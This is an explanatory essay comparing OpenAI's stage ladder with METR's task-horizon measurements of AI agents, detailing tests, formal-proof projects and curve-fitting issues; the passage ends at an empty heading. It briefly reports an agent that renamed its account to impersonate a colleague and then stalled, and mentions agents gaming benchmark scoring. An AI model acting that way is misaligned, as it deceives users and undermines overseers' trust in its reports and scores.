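# AI agency as a lengthening task horizon or a discrete stage

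## The agent stage and the task horizon

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for it, so companies and researchers have drawn up capability ladders to describe their progress. These are ordered lists of the stages they expect AI to pass through on the way to AGI. One stage usually involves agents. An agent is an AI model together with the software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it act over many steps. For example, an agent can book a flight for someone, where a chatbot would explain how to book it.

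On a ladder of AI stages, a system has either reached the agent stage or it hasn't. People who measure agents instead use the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. That length grows as new models come out, and no point on the scale is labelled "agent". So it is unclear whether the agent stage is a real break in AI progress or a dividing line that somebody has imposed on a continuous increase.

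### OpenAI's five stages

The ladder at issue comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 9 July 2024 its leaders showed employees a set of five levels at an all-hands meeting, and two days later the public could read about them in Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. Executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together to track progress toward software that outperforms people, and to help others understand the company's thinking about safety. They regarded the list as a work in progress and meant to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the definitions from the company's document, which are one line each:

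1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

OpenAI's leaders placed the company on the first level at the time, close to the second. The third level is the agent stage, in which systems act on a user's behalf, for several days according to Bloomberg.

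These definitions are thin. Axios suspected that the AI companies were just replacing old vague terms with new ones. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI isn't on the list, so a reader can't tell which level would count as reaching it.

Google DeepMind's own ladder, published eight months earlier, grades performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank a system by how it compares with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. An "emerging" system is about level with an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, whose top level is "AI as an Agent", and they argue that more capable systems make the higher levels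 possible without obliging anyone to use them. Axios overlooked this second scale when it wrote that neither company's levels mention autonomy. OpenAI places agents before AI that helps with invention, while Morris and colleagues reserve the word for full autonomy, which they expect to become workable only with systems at the 99th percentile or above.

DeepMind's grades are explicitly cut-offs on a continuous scale, so using them doesn't require believing that anything special happens between the 89th percentile and the 90th. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, describes the 2023 framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, and proposes a profile of scores across ten faculties such as memory and reasoning. OpenAI's agent stage could also be a cut-off on a continuous scale, but its one-line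 definition doesn't specify what that scale would measure.

### Rating AI by how long the work takes people

The natural candidate for that quantity is the task horizon. It is based on human task time, the time a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete a task. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes about three seconds. Rewriting a tool that simulates trades so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes about eight hours. Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and an agent's task horizon is the human task time at which its predicted chance of success falls to 50%. The horizon is shorter if measured at a stricter reliability level, such as 80%.

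Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model of that year, at around 110 minutes. This means o3 had a roughly even chance of completing a software task that would take a competent newcomer that long. Later models have much longer horizons.

The horizon is the amount of human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% chance of success, as METR (2026), the research organisation that made the measurement, has clarified. o3's 110-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that it worked for 110 minutes and then stopped. When agents succeed, they are usually much faster than people. Run length is a separate measure of how long an agent works without a person stepping in. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can be given every task shorter than two hours. METR points out that some jobs are worth automating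 only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes in them are damaging and hard to spot.

The idea of a task horizon predates its measurement. Kwa and colleagues credit it to two reports from 2020, Joseph Carlsmith's on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain and Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, announced in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020). Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, which depends in part on how much data a model must process before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. She called this the "effective horizon length" and measured it in subjective seconds. This feedback is immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but may take years when the task is founding a company. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project,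 the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, explains that this matters because a developer can easily set a model a billion next-word predictions, but a billion rounds of a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours.

Cotra's horizon is a property of a training problem rather than a score for a finished model, and a long horizon means that training takes a lot of compute. Like the later versions, hers rests on the hunch that length is a large part of what makes tasks hard for AI.

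In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that treating AGI as a yes-or-no matter was becoming less useful, and proposed a spectrum instead. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The time limit applies only to the experts, and the AI may take as long as it likes. A one-second AGI has to beat them at trivia and recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at things like founding a startup or writing an operating system. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat them at basically everything, because longer projects almost always break down into parts that can be done without considering the whole. In May 2023 he judged existing systems to be one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from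 becoming one-hour AGIs.

A commenter who had helped design a new kind of lidar, a laser-ranging instrument, objected that it matters what the person is doing during that month. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a month, and AI might do it soon. Working out the design principles of an unfamiliar lidar also takes a month, but the commenter thought language models would be unable to do it until someone found new algorithms. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but held that it would master them closer together than one would expect without his framework. The task horizon relies on the same assumption. If tasks of equal length varied widely in difficulty for AI, an agent's horizon would mostly reflect which tasks the testers had picked.

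METR turned Ngo's definition into a measurement by requiring much less of the AI. A t-AGI must beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, but Kwa and colleagues measured only how often an agent reached a passing score on software and research tasks, and compared it with skilled people who were new to each task. They timed the people, ran the agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve. They say that an AI with a one-month horizon on software is not a one-month AGI.

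### Two models of the same progress

Someone who believes in the ladder and someone who believes in the curve should expect to see different things.

On the stage model, becoming an agent is a qualitative change. Before some date AI systems can't usefully act on a person's behalf and after it they can, and observers using different but sensible tests should settle on roughly the same date. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated progress by stages. He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems with novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that work in the physical world might follow in 2027. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, says one of the main uses of a term like AGI is to predict a phase change. People use "agent" in the same way to mark a smaller change.

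The threshold model needs only a curve and a cut-off. The curve is the task horizon of the best available models over time. The threshold is the horizon, at a stated reliability level and in a stated domain, that somebody takes to count as reaching the stage, and the crossing date is the release date of the first model to get there. Suppose the horizon stands at $h$ today and has a steady doubling time $D$. Then a threshold of $H$ lies

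$$D \cdot \log_2(H/h)$$

in the future. Doubling the threshold puts the date off by exactly $D$, whether the change is from one hour to two or from one week to two. On this model the date of the agent stage is partly a fact about AI and partly a fact about whoever chose $H$.

Ngo made a similar calculation in a comment under his own post, two years before METR had its curve. Another forecaster had asked when AI would pursue goals coherently over several days. Ngo started with t at one second, counted a day as 10,000 seconds, and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months. Reaching a day would then take four tenfold increases, or six years, and he answered six to seven years. He added that more careful case studies could persuade him to double or halve the 18 months. By the same calculation, periods ten times as long would take another 18 months to reach.

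OpenAI has used both models. In November 2025 it described progress by how long tasks take a person. It expected systems that could handle days or weeks of work soon, and admitted that it did not know how to think about centuries. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached a stage, the "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This looks like a discrete stage, but because its definition includes human task time, it is close to being a threshold on the task horizon.

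The models are harder to tell apart than the formula suggests, partly because steady growth can have abrupt effects. If a job consists of four-hour tasks, an agent with a ten-minute horizon is nearly useless for it, while one with a two-day horizon might take over most of it. Someone who accepts the threshold model can agree with all of this and still deny that the agents themselves changed abruptly.

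Growth may also speed up. The forecaster who asked Ngo the question expected t to rise slowly and then ever faster, in part because AIs that were good at half-hour tasks would start to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project adds that people manage long projects with a limited set of skills, such as planning and learning on the job, so beyond some point longer tasks should require few new ones. If the horizon did accelerate like this, AIs would pass the one-week and one-year thresholds in quick succession. The crossing date would then barely depend on the cut-off, and the lengthening horizon would look much like a discrete stage. To tell whether this is happening, one would therefore look for a break in the growth and check how far the crossing date moves when the cut-off changes.

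The horizon may also be the wrong quantity altogether. *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, a 2026 proposal for measuring self-directed behaviour, argues that the horizon measures how much a system gets done once somebody has told it to act, which leaves open whether it would do anything unprompted. If "agent" meant a system that acts unprompted, no horizon, however long, would show that a system was one. The objection has much less force against OpenAI's stage, which concerns acting on a user's behalf.

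### The ordering claim and what forecasters stand to lose

A ladder also includes an ordering claim, which is that AI reaches the stages in the order listed. For OpenAI's ladder, that means reasoners before agents and agents before innovators. Goldman was already speculating in 2024 that the company might skip a level or two. On the stage model, the ordering claim is a forecast people can act on, since nobody needs to prepare for innovators until there are agents. On the threshold model, a cut-off determines the date of each stage, and the order of the stages may also depend on the cut-offs.

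Forecasters care which model is right because it determines what they can extrapolate. If agency grows along a curve, they can try to date a stage years ahead. Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one month of working time, partly because of Ngo's description of a one-month AGI, and extrapolated the trend to it. A forecaster at the research group Epoch AI did the same for a single software job, guessing how many days it would take a person and then checking when the trend would reach that length. If agency is a discrete stage, forecasters have no trend to extend and can rely only on somebody's sense that the stage is near. But a curve can give a false sense of precision. METR warns that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how sharply growth accelerates, can move the arrival of the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Cotra's older method, which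 worked from the cost of training, had given a median of 2050 for AGI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Whether agency arrives as a stage or along a curve also matters for safety, because many developers have committed to basing precautions on measurements of what their models can do. If it arrives as a stage, a developer can watch for the change and respond. If it arrives along a curve, the developer's choice of cut-off determines when precautions begin, with no visible event to prompt a correction if the cut-off is wrong. The order in which abilities arrive can also create dangers. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

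## Turning the description of the agent stage into a test

Dating the start of the agent stage requires a test that a system can pass or fail, and OpenAI never published one. The only available descriptions are the one-line definition and a slightly fuller one from the press. Together they allow three tests, which give very different answers.

Any model that has tools and uses them is an agent under the wording that Axios printed, "systems that can take actions". We can call this the tool test. Bloomberg's article, which TechCentral republished, describes agents that "can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf". This adds a duration but leaves it unclear what lasts several days. The test should measure run length if the duration refers to the agent's activity, or the task horizon if it refers to how long a person would take to do the work.

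Grammatically, the description fits the run-length test better, since it is the AI that spends the days. The horizon test requires a comparison with people, which the description of agents lacks. Bloomberg's description of the level below includes one, with reasoners solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no access to tools. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would want an AI to be busy for days unless it got a lot of work done, and the horizon measures the amount of work.

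### Having tools

If using tools is enough to make an AI system an agent, AI reached the agent stage before OpenAI drew up its list of stages. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, letting it search the web, write files and run code to pursue a goal the user had typed in. That same month, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services.

These systems could act, but they usually failed to finish their tasks. In *WebArena* (2023), Zhou and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent a browser and everyday tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. It completed 14% of them, while people completed 78%. Long tasks were even harder. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 implies a horizon of under ten minutes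 in March 2023.

OpenAI's leaders presumably didn't have the tool test in mind, because OpenAI's models had already been using tools for over a year when the leaders placed the company on the first level in July 2024. The test rules out a plain chatbot, but it can't distinguish a system that fails at most of what it tries from one that completes a week's work.

### Running for days

Some AI systems have now run for days, most visibly in mathematics. In two 2026 projects, AI agents formalised famous proofs, which means rewriting them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

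One was the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalising the proof to take years. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did it in 11 days in August 2026 with dozens of Claude agents, which proved some 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the mathematical guidance by occasionally telling the agents what to prioritise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem.

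The other was the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the project took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Dozens of agents took part here too, but Axiom Math's engineers and mathematicians directed them. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 human contributors, and they started the agents off with a blueprint of 108 milestones.

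Both projects lasted long enough for the run-length test, but neither was one agent working alone for weeks. In the Fermat run, the agents worked in parallel and usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic's first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, so that an agent can look up what to prove next. Some of the persistence therefore came from the platform's records. In Axiom's project, people were also directing the work, so the 24 days aren't strictly a run length.

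A later experiment shows the problem with run length more clearly. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 Claude agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or steering from researchers. They had an easier start, with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Even so, it is absurd for the test to count the team that took 11 days with occasional guidance as more of an agent than the team that took just over one day with none. Adding up the hours of all 1,000 agents doesn't fix the measure, because the same run then comes to as much as 28,700 hours, or more than three years.

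Run length depends on how many agents work at the same time and on the machines they use. When Martin's team ran agents on a single shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the team had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A group led from Tsinghua University in China has been formalising parts of the same classification with its own system, whose longest single run lasted 9.17 days. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system works on independent pieces at the same time, which made it 4.2 times faster than doing them one after another. Turning this feature off would lengthen the system's runs and so improve its score on a run-length test.

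OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour. That total could come from many agents running briefly or a few running for a long time.

An agent can also run for a long time because it is stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, but if it had continued for several days, it would have passed a test based only on run length. The paper also points out that, in less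 extreme cases, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run is often a sign of error.

Counting only successful runs would exclude the waiting agent but still penalise speed, since an agent that finished three days of human work in an afternoon would fail. Run length is a better guide to supervision, because it is the time in which things can go wrong before a person looks.

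### Doing days of work

The task horizon avoids these problems because it measures how long a task takes a person, so working fast doesn't count against an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, much of agents' speed comes from taking fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person would try things out and look things up.

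Stringing short tasks together doesn't help either. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could take one each. The same goes for searching an enormous text for a few facts. METR's example of a properly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR therefore describes the horizon as an amount of *serial* human labour.

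By this standard it is unclear how long a task the Fermat proof was. Its 29,500 theorems build on one another, so they weren't separate problems, and the early attempts failed because of those dependencies. In the Tsinghua group's project, the longest chain of dependent statements has 458 layers. But once the agents had a graph of which statements were ready to prove, many of them could work at once, so the proof wasn't years of purely serial work either. Martin thinks it suited a team because the work can be split up. The run also doesn't give a success rate, which any horizon measurement requires. It was one success after a number of failures, and the agents were following a proof that mathematicians had already written.

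METR's tasks come with human times and success rates, but they may not be long enough for this test. Even if "several days" means only three eight-hour working days, that is 24 hours of human work, and in May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. A tester would need a set of longer tasks to show that a model passes the horizon test.

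### What a horizon leaves out

A well-measured horizon still covers only part of what people mean by agency. Some researchers treat agency as several properties that each come in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on four of them. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how well it can perceive and change its environment. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal it can pursue, for instance whether it can break a goal into parts. Generality is the range of roles and tasks it can handle. These grades give each system a profile but don't set a single point at which it becomes an agent. A self-driving taxi would score high on autonomy and low on generality, and an ordinary chatbot would score the reverse.

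The horizon partly reflects efficacy and goal complexity. Longer tasks tend to involve more complicated goals, and Kwa and colleagues think horizons have grown mainly because models have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. The horizon doesn't measure generality, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It doesn't measure autonomy either, because every agent METR tests has the same amount, with instructions at the start and nobody to consult afterwards.

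Autonomy may not belong in a measure of ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can choose how autonomous to make an agent separately from how capable it is. For example, an agent with a week-long horizon would keep that horizon if its developer made it ask before every step. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer can only watch and, if necessary, stop the agent. Peng was probably close to an observer and Axiom's staff were nearer to collaborators, even though their agents were doing much the same kind of work.

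The horizon does not measure an AI's ability to choose goals, because someone else writes the tasks in METR's tests. This hardly matters for OpenAI's stage, since an agent that acts on a user's behalf takes its goal from the user. An AI that chose its own goals would be a different and more worrying kind of system.

Acting unprompted is a harder case, because users may want an agent to notice a problem before they do. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, can watch a chat channel and start on an issue without being tagged. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti predicts that in a year or two 90% of agent sessions will be proactive in this way. He sells such an agent, so the number deserves some suspicion. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* faulted the task horizon for missing this kind of behaviour. Whether it should be part of the agent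 stage depends on how one understands "on a user's behalf". A human assistant who never did anything unasked would still be acting for their employer, so requiring unprompted action seems too strict.

Users and developers largely set what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers both users approving steps as the agent works and developers writing approval rules into its standing instructions. But permission also affects what should count as success. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it using only authorised actions. The agent that renamed its account would have failed by the stricter standard even if it had gone on to copy the code and start the server. METR likewise has people review runs in which an agent may have gamed the scoring, and corrects the scores before calculating a horizon. A test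 of acting on someone's behalf needs a rule against unauthorised actions, because an agent that does something the user has forbidden hasn't done what the user asked.

The most serious gap concerns human help. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the project completely independently. It says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person. OpenAI sorted its researchers' requests to coding agents by how long a person would need for them, and found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. Counting interventions isn't quite enough, because METR expects that an agent which needs half as many will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention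 will take more human labour.

### A checklist for a usable test

A test for the agent stage has to fix five things before anyone runs it:

1. The domain, meaning the kind of work and the tools available. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a pass in one domain says little about another.
2. The reliability level. An even chance of success may be fine for code that a user can check in a minute, but it is hopeless for paying invoices.
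3. The duration, in hours. "Several days" could mean 24 hours of work or 72, and a tester who picks the number after seeing the results can get either answer.
4. The kind of clock. Human task time is the right one for the amount of work, and the tester should also specify whose time it is, since a newcomer needs longer than someone who knows the project. It is risky to let the agents estimate it. On the fifth morning of the Fermat run, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one theorem, and they proved the last part that evening.
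5. The amount of human help. This includes who splits up the work, how often people may step in, and which actions need approval. Automatic help needs a rule as well: in Martin's experiment, nobody steered the agents, but the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going. The tester should also settle whether the candidate is one agent or a team.

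OpenAI's "research intern" of September 2026 meets the requirements on this list much better than its agent stage of 2024. The domain is well-defined research tasks, the duration is a few days, and the clock is a skilled researcher's working time. But the definition gives no reliability level, and "under human direction" could cover anything from a single instruction to constant supervision. OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal according to its own measurements, but an outsider couldn't check this from the definition alone.

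## Measuring an agent's task horizon

METR builds software tasks that a program can score and measures how long people take to complete them. It then has each agent try every task several times, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human task time, and reads the horizon off that curve.

### Building the tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. They wrote 66 of these themselves so that the suite could also measure models from before 2023. Each of the 66 is a single step in a developer's work, such as identifying which file is a shell script, and takes between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and each counts as eight hours long.

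Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think a task has to take about an hour before it could be a useful project in its own right. An eight-hour task, such as speeding up a trading tool, is a valuable project.

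People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools, and the same program scores their work. Many tasks are pass or fail. The others give a continuous score, so they need a pass mark. For HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target METR gave the people, and for RE-Bench it is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

The people METR hired had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made just over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human task time, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks,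 so the researchers estimated them.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours, up from 14 in the previous suite (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a typical task in this suite had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

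### Fitting the curve

Before the real test, METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose software that suits it. It then runs the agent on every task in the main suite, originally eight times and now six. The curve that METR fits to the results is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ is the agent's horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon by construction.

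For each agent, METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the agent's actual record of passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are closely related, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as four tasks.

Take Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its horizon is 11 hours and 59 minutes, and its curve passes through 80% at roughly 70 minutes. Those two points fix the slope. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so

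$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log(719/70)} \approx \frac{1.39}{2.33} \approx 0.6$$

For a four-hour task, $\log(12/4)$ is about 1.1. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.66, and $\sigma(0.66)$ is also about 0.66, so Opus 4.6 should complete about two thirds of four-hour tasks. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

| Human task time | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
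| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at its horizon. Each doubling of the task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails nearly one in five one-hour tasks and should complete two in five tasks that take a person 24 hours.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is more consistent on each task than a coin toss would be. METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. An agent's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared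 with about 60% if runs were independent draws from METR's curve. The horizon therefore largely describes which tasks an agent can do, and trying again will often not help.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human task time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. They found that it rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than the kind METR uses. It also put the horizons of some models in the flat region outside METR's original 95% intervals. Ten minutes would be a bad threshold because it falls in that region,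 so two models of nearly equal ability could land on opposite sides of it.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model a unitless ability score based on which tasks it could do. After rescaling, these scores almost coincided with METR's published horizons, matching them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of the models' ability even where its hours and minutes are wrong. This only partly helps the threshold model, because a threshold in hours depends on the hours being right.

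### Horizons from two seconds to 27 hours

The published horizons cover more than four orders of magnitude:

| Model | Release | Task suite | 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Original | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | January 2026 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Original | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
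| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | January 2026 | 12 h (5.3 h to 66 h) |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | November 2026 | Up to 27 h |

METR calculates confidence intervals for the horizon by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval shows how different the horizon might have been if METR had built other tasks of the same kind.

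The intervals used to extend about a factor of two in each direction, but are much wider for recent models. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote in a METR note on its limitations that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

Comparisons between models are somewhat safer because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, so an unluckily hard set of tasks would lower all the horizons together. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it. Kwa says the slope comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But he still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

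The 27-hour figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and applies to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and also more open-ended ones.

The increase from 12 hours to 27 reflects both better models and a change in the tasks. When METR introduced the January suite, it acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which slightly changed what it was estimating. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way for tasks beyond the old range. It might level off again or rise steeply, and the usual curve wouldn't show this.

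Cotra's forecasts show how unsettled task-horizon figures can be. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that guess was much too low. The November measurement was close to her original guess, though it used different tasks.

### Too few long tasks

The reliability of a horizon estimate depends on the tasks close to it in length, and there have never been many. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rested on six years of earlier measurements and on similar trends in other datasets. This evidence supports the trend well, but it doesn't make the estimate for any one model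 more precise.

The January suite had more long tasks but none over 30 hours. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it published a result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Finding the point where success drops to 50% requires many tasks that the agent mostly fails and many that it mostly passes. For an agent with a 20-hour horizon, the only tasks longer than the horizon took between 20 and 30 hours, so the estimate depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

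METR changed its data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed a few. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

METR's curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail one, the fit can accommodate the failure only by flattening the whole curve, which then reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Tasks of 50 or 100 hours would have constrained the long-task end of the curve, but there weren't any.

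The choice of curve shape changed the estimated horizon by several hours. METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives, including some with no fixed shape, and these lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves too flat and lengthened recent models' estimated horizons by as much as a quarter.

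The human times for long tasks were also less reliable. Researchers had to estimate the time for any task that nobody had attempted or completed successfully. Most of the longer tasks had no measured times, a point that Kwa attributes in a note to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. On tasks where METR had guessed a time before measuring one, about 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of the true length. Single human attempts were only a little better, with 80% within a factor of three. The true length of a task guessed at 16 hours could therefore easily be anywhere from four hours to 64.

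Errors like these don't simply cancel out, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest in the suite if someone overestimated it. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their labels, which makes an agent that passes them look better than it is. When METR relabelled every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by 10–15%.

For its other correction, METR added extra random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half. The method is rough, and METR couldn't rule out either no correction or a 60% correction for the best models.

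### Whose time, and what happens to failed attempts

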